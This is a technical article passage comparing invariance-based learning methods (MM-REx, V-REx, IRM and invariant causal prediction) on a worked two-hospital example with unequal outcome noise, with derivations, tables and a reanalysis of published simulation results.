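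| Predictor | Weight on effect (β) | Risk in D | Risk in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| ERM (λ = 1/2) | 0.71 | 8.67 | 12.84 |
| Group DRO (λ = 0) | 0.80 | 4.64 | 16.04 |
| MM-REx, λ = −1 | 0.875 | 2.33 | 19.16 |
| MM-REx, λ = −10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 23.59 |
| Effect-only (limit) | 1 | 1 | 25 |

In D, the prescription is the better guide to the recorded reading because it also reflects the large measurement error. The causal predictor does not use the prescription, so its risk there is 100. In E, the prescription is the worse guide. Making λ more negative lowers the risk in D and raises it in E.

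Both answers come from one formula with different ceilings. Suppose the outcome noise variance can be anything up to V and the variance of the noise in the prescription anything up to W. The risk rises with both variances, so the worst case has both at their ceilings, and the best linear predictor for it has

$$\beta = \frac{V}{V+W}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{W}{V+W}.$$

MM-REx sets V = 4 − 3λ and W = 1. If W instead grows without limit, the formula gives the causal predictor. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' result that the causal coefficients minimize the worst-case risk when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily strong. Their result has no interventions on the outcome, but the conclusion still holds when the outcome noise changes, as long as V is finite, because the causal predictor's worst-case risk is then V and any predictor that uses the prescription has unbounded worst-case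 risk. If both kinds of change are possible, with V = 100 and W = 25, the best predictor lies between the two extremes. The formula gives β = 0.8 and a worst-case risk of 20, compared with 100 for the causal predictor and 25 for the effect-only one.

The only evidence about W in the training data from A and B is that the prescription noise has variance 1 in both hospitals. Using MM-REx means assuming that a shift absent from training will not occur later. If the two hospitals had differed in Var(N2) instead, a very negative λ would lead to the causal predictor, as a large penalty does in V-REx.

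MM-REx therefore suits researchers who want low worst-case risk over larger versions of the shifts already seen, while the causal predictor suits those who need the error to stay bounded whatever happens to the inputs. Most people who turn to invariance methods want that bound, so this defence of MM-REx doesn't help them much.

### Underfitting and inherent noise

MM-REx also cannot distinguish underfitting from inherent noise, a weakness that Krueger and colleagues acknowledge in V-REx. A hospital's risk may be high because the model fits its patients badly or because nobody could predict their readings well. These causes can't be separated using the risks alone, and MM-REx gives the hospital more weight in either case.

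The extra weight helps when the cause is underfitting. Suppose a model can only output one number for all patients. Young patients have a reading of 0 and old patients a reading of 2, without noise. One patient in ten is old in hospital A, and one in two is old in hospital B. ERM outputs 0.6, which is closer to the young patients' reading, so its risk is 0.52 in A and 1.16 in B. MM-REx with any λ ≤ 0 outputs 1, and its risk is 1 for every mix of ages. In a hospital with only old patients, ERM's risk would be 1.96.

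When the cause is noise, the extra weight can do harm even if there is no effect feature in the data. Let the dose be the only input, and keep the model Y = X1 + NY. Hospital A uses a wide range of doses and a good device, so the dose has variance 4 and the outcome noise variance 1. Hospital B uses a narrow range and a poor device, with the two variances reversed. A predictor αX1 has risks

$$R_A = 4(1-\alpha)^2 + 1, \qquad R_B = (1-\alpha)^2 + 4.$$

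The causal predictor, α = 1, has risks of 1 and 4, the lowest possible in each hospital. The risks are equal only when (1 − α)² = 1, so α is either 0, which ignores the dose, or 2, which doubles its effect. Both risks are then 5. Group DRO selects the causal predictor here, but MM-REx selects one of the two equal-risk predictors when λ is below −1/3.

The extrapolation defence does not apply here. Neither hospital is less variable than the other in every respect, so Shen and colleagues' condition fails. The imagined hospital would need a dose variance of 1 + 3λ, which is negative below λ = −1/3, so no real hospital corresponds to it. In every hospital where doses vary and affect the reading as they do in A and B, the causal predictor has a lower risk than either solution, however noisy the device.

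## How does invariant risk minimization treat the same data?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) recovers the causal predictor from hospitals A and B, using the same data and squared error that led V-REx and MM-REx to the effect-only predictor. IRM compares the best prediction rules rather than the sizes of the risks, as those two methods do, and extra outcome noise doesn't change the best rule for a given dose.

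Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the inputs into features, and a rule w that predicts from those features. IRM then solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every environment } e.$$

IRM requires the same rule w to be the best one for its features in every environment. Under squared error, the best rule is the expected outcome given the features, so this amounts to mean invariance for the features IRM chooses. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) point out in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that methods such as V-REx also need higher moments of the outcome to match. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives the same reason for IRM's advantage when some environments are inherently noisier.

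In the two hospitals, separate regressions show which features pass.

| Features | Best rule in A | Best rule in B |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | X1 | X1 |
| Prescription | 0.67 X2 | 0.83 X2 |
| Dose and prescription | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2 |

### From IRM to a gradient penalty

The constraint contains a minimization of its own for each environment, which makes the problem hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, lets f be the whole predictor and asks whether multiplying its predictions by a number w other than 1 would lower the risk. If 1 is the best multiplier, the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero there. IRMv1 penalizes the square of this derivative:

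$$\min_f \sum_e R_e(f) + \gamma \sum_e G_e(f)^2, \qquad G_e(f) = \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}.$$

The weight γ has the same role as in V-REx. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor has zero gradient in every environment exactly when some linear representation and rule satisfy the original constraint, so little is lost for linear predictors by using the gradient in place of that constraint.

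"Invariant Risk Minimization" also considers a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and each environment's own best rule, but this distance can jump near the right answer. Suppose the features are X1 and 0.01 X2, and w uses only the first. Hospital A's best rule puts a weight of 50 on the second feature to make up for its small scale, so the distance is very large. If the factor 0.01 becomes exactly zero, the distance drops to zero, while the gradient has no such jump.

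### Why the noise level drops out

For squared error, the gradient is

$$G_e(f) = 2E_e[f(X)\,(f(X) - Y)],$$

which is zero when a predictor's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. The causal predictor's error is −N, and N averages to zero at every value of the causes, so the gradient is zero in every environment. The variance of N never enters, and it may even depend on the causes.

Multiplying the causal predictor by w gives risks of (1 − w)² + 1 in A and (1 − w)² + 4 in B. The extra noise raises B's risk by 3 at every w, so the risk is still lowest at w = 1.

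Multiplying the effect-only predictor by w gives

$$R_A = 2(1-w)^2 + w^2, \qquad R_B = 5(1-w)^2 + w^2.$$

These curves meet at w = 1, where both risks are 1, so V-REx selects the predictor. But the risk is lowest at w = 2/3 in A, where it is 0.67, and at w = 5/6 in B, where it is 0.83. Shrinking the predictions lowers the risk because the prescription contains its own noise N2, which is also the prediction's error, so predictions and errors are correlated. At w = 1, the gradient is 2Var(N2) = 2 in both hospitals.

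### Solving the two-environment example

For a general linear predictor αX1 + βX2, multiply the prediction by its error and keep the squared noise terms, since the others average to zero. With outcome noise of variance s, half the gradient is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}G = (\alpha+\beta)(\alpha+\beta-1) + \beta^2 - s\,\beta(1-\beta).$$

This must be zero at both s = 1 and s = 4. Subtracting one condition from the other leaves 3β(1 − β) = 0, so β is 0 or 1.

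If β = 1, the remaining condition is α² + α + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. If β = 0, the condition becomes α(α − 1) = 0, so α is 0 or 1. Only two linear predictors therefore satisfy IRM's constraint in both hospitals, the causal predictor and the zero predictor, which predicts the average reading for every patient. The causal predictor has an average risk of 2.5 and the zero predictor 3.5, so IRM selects the causal one.

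| Predictor | α | β | Gradient in A | Gradient in B | Average risk | Variance of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| ERM | 2/7 | 5/7 | 0.61 | −0.61 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Effect-only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The change in outcome noise that caused V-REx's error allows IRM to identify the effect feature, because the prescription's regression weight, s/(s + 1), differs between the two hospitals. If both hospitals had the same s, the two conditions would be identical, the ERM solution would satisfy them, and IRM would keep it.

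IRM also keeps the ERM solution if only the range of doses differs, because the regression weights are then the same in both hospitals. The weights also stay the same if the outcome noise and the prescription noise grow in proportion. For example, if both variances are 1 in A and 4 in B, equal weights on dose and prescription are best in both hospitals. Unequal outcome noise therefore helps IRM only if it changes how well the prescription predicts the outcome compared with the dose.

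### The search for the minimum

A finite penalty weight does not necessarily give a predictor close to the causal one. The table shows the predictor that minimizes the IRMv1 objective in the example and its risk in hospital C, where the prescription is unrelated to the reading.

| Penalty weight γ | Weight on cause (α) | Weight on effect (β) | Risk in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.02 |
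| 1 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 2.47 |
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.82 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A weak penalty makes the predictor worse than ERM in C. At γ ≈ 7, the lowest point jumps to near the causal predictor. A researcher who tried only small values of γ would conclude that IRM fails in the same way as V-REx.

Even with a large γ, the optimizer may not find the lowest point of the objective. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the objective is not convex and that the result depends on the starting point. In this example, the penalty term (before multiplying by γ) is 0.75 at the ERM solution and at least 1.125 wherever β = 1/2, and the sum of the risks is also higher there. An optimizer that starts from the ERM solution and only lowers the objective therefore cannot cross β = 1/2, whatever γ is. With a large γ, it ends near α = −0.32 and β = 0.82, where the risk in C is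 about 3.4.

This matters because training often begins with a weak penalty. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) followed the original IRM work in its image experiments and imposed the large penalty only after 190 steps. In the hospital example, a warm-up long enough to reach the ERM solution would keep the optimizer from reaching the causal one. Starting from zero weights with a large penalty doesn't help either, because the optimizer stays near the zero predictor. It is safer to start from several points and keep the result with the lowest objective.

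### When differences in outcome noise are not enough

The solution above also depended on α² + α + 1 = 0 having no real roots. The constant 1 is Var(N2), and the equation has real roots when Var(N2) is 1/4 or less. If physicians prescribe so consistently that Var(N2) = 0.16, the predictor X2 − 0.2 X1 has zero gradient and a risk of 0.20 in both hospitals, so IRM selects it over the causal predictor. If the prescription then becomes unrelated to the reading, as in hospital C, this predictor's risk is 2.60, compared with 2.02 for ERM's predictor and 1 for the causal predictor.

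Adding hospitals with other noise levels would not remove this solution. When β = 1, the outcome noise cancels out of the prediction error, so the gradient is the same at every noise level. Adding a hospital where physicians prescribed less consistently would remove the solution, because that hospital's gradient at the solution would not be zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear models excludes such cases by requiring the environments to differ enough. For a predictor with two inputs and a single feature, it requires at least three environments that differ in enough directions. Hospitals that differ only in outcome noise never meet this condition, however many there are. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments are often enough in practice, and two were enough in the original example, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

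More effect features make the problem worse. A real patient file may hold several entries that staff made after seeing the reading. Suppose there are four, each equal to the reading plus independent noise of variance 1. Their average has noise of variance 1/4, which is just small enough that the average minus half the dose has zero gradient in both hospitals. Its risk is 0.5 in each.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a related limit for classification with linear models and unlimited data. In their model, IRM needs more environments than there are features whose relation to the label changes. Otherwise, the IRM solution uses some of those features and has a lower training risk than the predictor that ignores them. Their model differs from the hospital model, but their result also gives reason to distrust IRM on files with many effect features and few hospitals.

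Flexible predictors cause trouble even when the linear solution is right. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) writes the IRMv1 condition as a single expectation per environment and argues that this is too weak to enforce invariance. Two hospitals give two equations, and a predictor with many parameters can satisfy both without being causal. In the original example with normal noise, let D = X2 − X1, the gap between the prescription and what the dose would lead one to expect. The predictor

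$$f = X_1 + 0.334\,D + 0.0232\,D^3$$

has zero gradient in A and B, up to rounding, and an average risk of about 0.90. If the model allows a cubic term, IRMv1 therefore no longer selects the causal predictor, whose average risk is 2.5. Full IRM would reject f, because patients with the same prediction have different expected readings in the two hospitals.

This supports a broader criticism in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021). The paper shows that the practical form of IRM can miss the intended invariance on very simple problems close to those that motivated IRM, and can then do worse than ERM in new environments. It traces the problem to the gap between the linear and full nonlinear versions of IRM. The case of consistent prescribing is different. With normal noise, the expected reading given the prediction X2 − 0.2 X1 equals that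 prediction in both hospitals, so a richer rule w would not reject it.

### If the mean is not quite fixed

IRM works with any finite noise variance, but it requires the expected reading at a given dose to be the same in both hospitals. Suppose B's device also exaggerates the effect of the dose by 10%, so that Y = 1.1 X1 + NY there. The best weight on the dose alone is now 1 in A and 1.1 in B, so neither hospital's causal predictor passes in both. The nonzero linear predictor that does pass has α ≈ 1.00 and β ≈ −0.03, with the small negative weight on the prescription making up for the difference.

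The error is small because the violation is small. Arjovsky and colleagues expect this in general, since IRM has no threshold at which it accepts or rejects a set of inputs. But the correction uses the prescription, so it depends on the prescribing rules staying the same.

### How much data the gradients need

The gradients so far have been exact. When estimated from n patients in a hospital, the gradient of the causal predictor scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 2√(s/n), which for n = 100 is 0.2 in A and 0.4 in B. The penalty squares this estimate, so the scatter adds 0.04 on average in A and 0.16 in B. Sampling therefore makes the penalty depend on the noise variance, which dropped out of the exact calculation, and the causal predictor receives a larger penalty in the noisier hospital.

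Arjovsky and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying gradients from two separate random batches of data instead of squaring one gradient, so that independent errors average out in the product. Ahuja and colleagues do the same with pairs of individual data points. The scatter remains in both estimates.

The scatter moves the solution. To a first approximation, the weight that IRM gives the prescription with n patients per hospital has a standard deviation of

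$$\frac{\sqrt{(s_A + s_B)/n}}{|s_B - s_A|}.$$

With noise variances of 1 and 4 and 100 patients in each hospital, this is about 0.07. If the variances were 1 and 1.2, it would be about 0.74, and the researcher would need roughly a hundred times as many patients for the same precision. IRM is therefore least precise when the noise levels are nearly equal, which is also when V-REx's penalty on the causal predictor is smallest. For a fixed total number of patients, the version of the formula for unequal samples shows that IRM is most precise with twice as many patients from B as from A.

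Ahuja and colleagues prove a more general bound for linear models with bounded noise. The number of data points that guarantees a solution close to the causal predictor grows with the fourth power of the largest contribution one data point can make to the gradient. That contribution can be larger when the outcome noise is larger, so the noisiest hospital can determine this number for all of them. The bound may require far more data than necessary. It is also stated for environments with the same noise variance, although the proof seems to use only the limit on the size of the noise. Kamath and colleagues call IRM "extremely fragile to sampling".

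## What happens in simulations with several variables?

The calculations so far used one cause, one effect feature and exact risks. Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on simulated tasks with ten causes, ten effect features and a limited sample, and Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on the same tasks. As the scalar model predicts, V-REx succeeds on these tasks when the noise in the effects varies between environments and fails when the outcome noise varies. It is harder to tell whether its errors also have the predicted size, because the predicted size depends on how large the true weights were.

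### Eight versions of one model

The tasks keep the chain from causes to outcome to effects:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = W_1 X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = W_2 Y + N_2.$$

X1 and X2 now have ten entries each, and W1 and W2 contain weights drawn from a normal distribution. The three training environments have the values e = 0.2, 2 and 5, where e is the standard deviation of whichever noise varies. Each experiment uses 1,000 samples from these environments.

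The simulation has eight versions, set by three choices with two options each. First, either the outcome noise has variance e² and the noise in the effects has variance 1, or the reverse. In both cases the causes also vary more as e grows, as in the original two-variable example. Second, the task is either fully observed (F), so the inputs include every cause of Y, or partially observed (P), with an added hidden variable of ten entries that affects the causes, the outcome and the effects. Third, the learner receives the inputs either unchanged (unscrambled, U) or after a rotation that mixes causes and effects in every column (scrambled, S).

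The environments have extremely different noise variances of 0.04, 4 and 25. The largest is 625 times the smallest, compared with 4 times for hospitals A and B. If the noise in hospital A's readings had a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, the same variance ratio would give hospital B a standard deviation of 125 mmHg.

The names of the two noise settings are easy to reverse. Arjovsky and colleagues use O for homoskedastic outcome noise and E for heteroskedastic outcome noise, but their printed formulas give O an outcome noise variance of e², which changes between environments, and E a constant variance of 1. Krueger and colleagues point out the mistake in a footnote to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* and add that the code has the names right. In their results, E means that the outcome noise varies. Anyone who reads these results using Arjovsky and colleagues' printed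 definitions will conclude that V-REx fails when the noise in the effects varies, which is the opposite of what happened.

### ERM, ICP and IRM

Arjovsky and colleagues compared IRM with ERM and with invariant causal prediction (ICP), which tests sets of inputs for a stable relation to the outcome and keeps the inputs common to all accepted sets. They scored each method by how far its weights on the causes were from the true ones, and by how much weight it put on the effects, which should get none.

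IRM had the most accurate weights on both causes and effects in all eight versions, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP, which requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, rejected most inputs, so it had small errors on the effects and large errors on the causes. Its small errors on the effects are not impressive, because a method that rejects every input has zero error on them.

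IRM's good result under unequal outcome noise follows partly from the design. In the fully observed version, half the gradient of a linear predictor has the form

$$\tfrac{1}{2}G_e = e^2 A + \sum_j b_j^2,$$

where the b's are the weights on the effects and A depends on the predictor but not on e. The gradient can be zero at two different values of e only if both terms are zero, so every b must be zero. Of the predictors that remain, the causal one has the lowest risk. The hospitals in the previous section had a fixed range of doses, and there four effect features were enough to give IRM a wrong solution. Here the causes become more variable together with the outcome noise, which removes such solutions however many effects there are.

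The tuning, however, put IRM at a disadvantage. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the penalty weight using the environment with e = 5. When the outcome noise varies, its variance in that environment is 25, and the outcome's effects help predict the outcome, so the causal predictor does not have the lowest error. IRM did well anyway, but anyone who copies this rule could choose too weak a penalty.

### V-REx on the same tasks

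Krueger and colleagues kept the experimental settings and ran 7 trials per task. The table gives the average squared error of the weights in the four unscrambled tasks.

| Noise that varies | Hidden common cause | Causes, IRM | Causes, V-REx | Effects, IRM | Effects, V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects | No | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| In the effects | Yes | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
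| In the outcome | No | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 19.15 |
| In the outcome | Yes | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.10 | 46.72 |

When the noise in the effects varies, IRM and V-REx perform about equally well, with all errors below 0.01. When the outcome noise varies, V-REx's error on the effects is nearly 190 times IRM's without a hidden common cause and about 470 times with one. The spread between trials is large (the paper gives ±3.3 and ±11.7 for V-REx's two figures), but far too small to explain the gap. Subtracting the variance of Y in each environment from that environment's risk did not solve the problem.

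IRM is also less accurate when the outcome noise varies. Its error of 0.10 on the effects corresponds to giving them a typical weight of about 0.3, while the exact solution gives them zero weight.

Krueger and colleagues report zero error on the effects for both methods in all four scrambled tasks, even where V-REx fails badly. V-REx's error on the causes rises from 0.039 to 7.76 when the outcome noise varies and nothing is hidden.

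A rotation should not have this effect, because every linear predictor on the original inputs has a counterpart on the rotated ones with the same risks and gradients. Both methods should therefore find the same solutions, apart from differences in sampling and optimization. The scoring probably explains the discrepancy. After a rotation, almost no true weight is exactly zero, so a program that identifies effects by their zero weights finds none and counts every weight as causal. The "causal" error would then be an average over all inputs. Averaging the two unscrambled errors gives 9.6 for V-REx, reasonably close to the reported 7.76, and 0.054 for IRM, compared with a reported 0.039. With a hidden common cause, the agreement is worse for V-REx (23.4 against 8.36), though its errors also vary most there.

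If this is right, the scrambled results confirm that V-REx does much worse than IRM under unequal outcome noise, but they contain no separate information about causes and effects.

### Do the errors match the scalar prediction?

If every true weight is 1 and the outcome noise varies, V-REx with a large penalty should approach the effect-only predictor, and both squared errors should be close to 1. The reported errors, 0.039 and 19.15, are both far from 1. They correspond to a predictor with nearly the right weights on the causes and typical weights of about 4.4 on the effects.

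No penalty setting would produce such a predictor if the true weights were 1. In the scalar version, a predictor with weights of 1 on the cause and 4.4 on the effect has a risk of roughly 31e² + 19, while the causal predictor's risk is e². The causal predictor's risk is lower in every environment and varies less between environments, so its V-REx objective would be lower at every penalty weight.

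The errors make sense if the true weights were much smaller. Suppose the cause affects the outcome, and the outcome affects the effect feature, each with a weight of 0.2. Cancelling the outcome noise then takes a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 on the effect, and the best weight on the cause is again 0. The squared errors are 0.04 for the cause and 25 for the effect, close to the reported 0.039 and 19.15. An error of 0.039 on the causes would then mean that V-REx had lost nearly all of the causal weights rather than recovered them.

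Neither paper gives the size of the weights. The public code for these tasks allows weights of 1, or random weights divided by the number of inputs, which come to roughly 0.2 per cause. The random weights fit the papers' description better, and they also fit the reported errors better in the tasks with a hidden common cause. If all weights were 1, the hidden variable would make the best weight on a single cause 1.5 instead of 1 in every environment. A weight of 1.5 would therefore satisfy IRM's condition, and its squared error would be 0.25. IRM's reported errors are 0.004 and 0.010, which are much closer to the value of about 0.0015 that the same calculation gives for weights of 0.2.

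In the public code, the outcome is a sum of parts with separate noise, and the ten effects respond to the parts. The predictor has to cancel the noise in each part, which again takes large weights. If all ten effects instead responded to one outcome with a weight of 0.2, a predictor weight of 0.5 on each would cancel the outcome noise, and the squared error would be only 0.25.

The errors fit the scalar prediction if the true weights were near 0.2, but not if they were near 1. The smaller value seems much more likely, but even then the match is only approximate. With a hidden common cause, V-REx's error on the causes is 0.078, about twice what zero weights would give. Either V-REx estimated some weights with the wrong sign, or the true weights in those trials were larger than 0.2.

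The smaller size also makes IRM look less impressive. A squared error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07, roughly a third of a true weight of 0.2.

### How far the simulations reach

These scores measure weights, not predictions. In a new environment where the ten effects were unrelated to the outcome and each had variance 1, V-REx's weights on them would add about 190 to the expected squared error, and IRM's would add about 1.

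All eight versions contain effect features by design, so a researcher can't use the results to estimate how often the failure occurs in real data, where such features may be rare or absent. Each version also varies only the outcome noise or only the noise in the effects, although real hospitals could easily differ in both.

The simulations use linear equations and normal noise, which particularly suits IRMv1. A linear model cannot represent the cubic predictor that made IRMv1 go wrong in the previous section. IRM's advantage in these tasks is therefore weak evidence about flexible models such as neural networks.

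A method that works on one kind of linear problem may fail on another. Słowik, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) proposed six small linear problems as "unit tests" for methods of this type, and none of the three recent methods they tried passed all six. Researchers still use simulations like these to test new penalties, usually alongside more realistic tests. For example, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) attributes part of IRMv1's weakness to training environments that are too similar, and tests two new penalty terms on synthetic structural equations and on larger models.

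## Why does invariant causal prediction reject the true causes, and which versions do not?

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which rejected most inputs in the simulations above, compares prediction errors between environments, as V-REx does. But it runs a significance test on every set of inputs instead of training a single predictor. With hospitals A and B, it rejects the dose, which is the true cause. Given enough data, it then returns no causes.

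### How ICP works

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that full-distribution invariance holds for some set S of inputs. In the linear case,

$$Y = \mu + \gamma \cdot X_S + \varepsilon,$$

where μ, γ and the whole distribution of the noise ε are the same everywhere, and ε is independent of the inputs in S. They prove that the direct causes form such a set if the environments differ only by interventions on other variables than Y. The method has three steps.

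1. For every set of inputs, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the set has this property.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report the inputs that belong to every set kept.

Several sets may pass, and the data do not show which one is the set of causes. If the true set is among them, any input that belongs to all of them must be a cause. ICP reports no causes if the empty set passes or, by convention, if no set passes.

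ICP has a guarantee that V-REx and IRM lack. Write S* for the true set and Ŝ for the reported one. Then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

This holds because the intersection lies inside S* whenever the test keeps S*, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. Only the test of S* has to be right, so ICP needs no correction for the number of sets it tries. The guarantee also holds however little the environments differ. If they are all identical, ICP will usually keep the empty set and so report no causes.

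Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The first fits a regression to the data from every environment except e, predicts the outcomes in e, and uses a Chow test to compare the size of the prediction errors with the residual variance of the fit. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals in each environment with those in the rest, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances.

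In simulations of 100 settings with 1,000 data sets each, ICP kept the rate of false selections at or below 5%, while the alternatives had error rates that reached 40% or more. But the alternatives often found more causes. ICP had the highest rate of exact recovery in 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that relies on non-normal noise.

### ICP in the two hospitals

The two-environment example has two inputs, so ICP tests four subsets of them. For each subset, the table shows whether the best regression is the same in both hospitals and how much residual variance it leaves. The last column gives the ratio of hospital B's residual variance to hospital A's when one regression is fitted to pooled data with equal numbers of patients from each hospital.

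| Set of inputs | Same regression in A and B? | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Ratio in pooled regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Dose (X1) | Yes | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Prescription (X2) | No | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| Dose and prescription | No | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.41 |

With unlimited data, ICP rejects all four sets. The dose has the right slope in both hospitals, and ICP rejects it only because the residual variance differs between them (1 and 4).

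If environments act directly on the outcome and no effects cancel exactly, then in large samples ICP rejects every set of predictors and identifies no causes. Bühlmann describes this behavior as a robustness property. The result is not very useful, but it makes no false claim about causes. V-REx, by contrast, moves all the weight to the prescription and produces a predictor that fails when prescribing changes.

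Unlike V-REx, ICP can also provide evidence that an assumption has failed, by rejecting every set of inputs. Keeping the empty set shows only that the data can't identify a cause. As a safeguard against failed assumptions in a study of yeast genes, Peters and colleagues made no prediction for a gene unless at least one set of inputs had a p-value above 0.1.

### How much data the caution needs

This result depends on the sample size. In a small sample, a test can miss a real difference, so ICP keeps the sets whose residual variances differ least. In the pooled regression, the ratio of residual variances between environments is 4 for the dose and only 1.21 for the prescription, because the prescription reflects most of the outcome noise. The F-test therefore needs a much smaller sample to reject the dose, which is the true cause, than to reject the prescription, which is an effect.

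With 100 patients per hospital and α = 5%, the faster version of ICP rejects the empty set in about 99% of data sets and the dose in almost all of them, but it keeps the prescription in nearly 90%. Every remaining set then contains the prescription, so ICP reports the prescription as a cause of the reading. This happens in about half of data sets with 500 patients per hospital and in about 2% with 2,000. The Chow version is better at detecting the change in the prescription's slope, but with 100 patients per hospital it still reports the prescription as a cause about half the time.

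The safeguard from the yeast study would not prevent this. With 100 patients per hospital, the prescription alone has a p-value above 0.1 in about four out of five data sets.

The guarantee assumes that the true set satisfies the hypothesis, so these error rates don't contradict it. But they mean that ICP's failure under unequal noise is conservative only in large samples. With a few hundred patients, ICP can make the same mistake as V-REx and report it at a 95% confidence level.

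### Allowing for a few bad hospitals

Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker hypothesis for cases where interventions on the outcome are rare. If at most V environments have such an intervention, ICP can keep a set of predictors whenever it passes the invariance test with some V or fewer environments left out. The researcher does not need to know which environments to leave out.

Suppose one of ten hospitals has the poor device and the other nine share a noise level. With V = 1, the dose passes once the test leaves out that hospital. The method needs most hospitals to have equal noise, so it fails if every hospital has its own noise level. With only A and B, leaving one out leaves nothing to compare, so every set passes.

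### Testing only the regression

Another option is to test only the coefficients, which Bühlmann suggests for cases where the coefficients are stable but the residual distribution changes. This replaces full-distribution invariance with mean invariance, which the dose satisfies in hospitals A and B.

The researcher can fit a separate regression in each hospital and compare the coefficients with a Wald test. Let b̂ be the vector of estimated coefficients in a hospital, including the intercept, and V̂ its estimated covariance matrix. The statistic is

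$$W = (\hat b_A - \hat b_B)^{\top} (\hat V_A + \hat V_B)^{-1} (\hat b_A - \hat b_B).$$

If the true coefficients are equal, W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coefficient. This holds even if the noise levels differ between hospitals, because W uses each hospital's own V̂.

A test that compares coefficients but assumes a common noise variance does not solve the problem, especially when the samples differ in size. With 400 patients in A and 100 in B, this test, run at the 5% level, rejects the true slope of the dose about 18% of the time. The pooled variance comes mostly from A, the less noisy hospital, so the test understates the uncertainty in B's slope. With the sample sizes reversed, the test rejects the true slope only about 0.4% of the time and has less power against wrong sets.

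The comparison has to include the intercept. The empty set has no slopes, so a test of slopes alone would always accept it, and ICP would never identify a cause.

The same choice arises with data collected over time, where the environments are blocks of consecutive observations. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters developed a version of ICP for such data that tests whether both the coefficients and the noise variance are constant. If a hospital replaced its device halfway through the records, the test could therefore reject the dose. Testing only the coefficients would avoid this.

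### Tests for nonlinear models

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) lets the outcome be any function of its causes plus noise. It restates ICP's hypothesis as a conditional independence, meaning that once we know the inputs in S, the environment gives no further information about Y. The paper compares six kinds of test, which respond differently to unequal noise because they detect different kinds of dependence between Y and the environment.

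*Invariant target prediction* fits one model that predicts Y from a set of inputs and another that also uses the environment label. It rejects the set if the label improves the predictions. Knowing the hospital does not change the expected reading at a given dose, so this test keeps the dose. The test has no power to detect a noise variance that depends on the environment, which Heinze-Deml and colleagues list as a weakness. But if the noise really does differ between hospitals, the researcher needs a test that ignores that difference.

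The *invariant residual distribution test* fits a nonlinear model to the pooled data and compares either the whole distributions of the residuals between environments or only their means and variances. Both versions reject the dose in A and B.

*Invariant conditional quantile prediction* uses the pooled data to predict quantiles of Y, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and checks whether the share of outcomes above each one is the same in every environment. In the example, the pooled 90% quantile lies about 1.9 above the expected reading. Only 2.9% of A's patients exceed it, compared with 17.1% of B's, so this test also rejects the dose. At the median, both shares are 50%, so a version that used only the median would keep the dose.

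Heinze-Deml and colleagues correctly say that the quantile test does not assume homoskedasticity, but they mean that the noise may depend on the inputs. The test still detects noise that depends on the environment, so their description could mislead a researcher who has hospitals like these.

The remaining three are a kernel test of conditional independence, a test of whether Y helps to predict the environment, and a test of whether the inputs and the environment help to predict the residuals. The first two are sensitive to any dependence, so they can reject the dose because, for instance, a reading far from its expected value is more likely to come from B. Whether the third rejects the dose depends on its settings. In their simulations, Heinze-Deml and colleagues predicted both the residuals and their absolute values, and the absolute values are larger in B.

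In about 27,500 simulations across 1,240 settings, the rate of false selections stayed close to or below the intended 5% for all six kinds of test. The average overlap between the reported and true sets of causes was around 0.4 for most methods, where 1 is a perfect match. The residual test that compares means and variances was the most reliable overall.

That recommendation does not apply to hospitals A and B. The simulations varied the sample size, the nonlinear functions, the interventions and the tails of the noise, but kept the outcome noise the same across environments. The test that performed best includes the variance comparison that rejects the dose.

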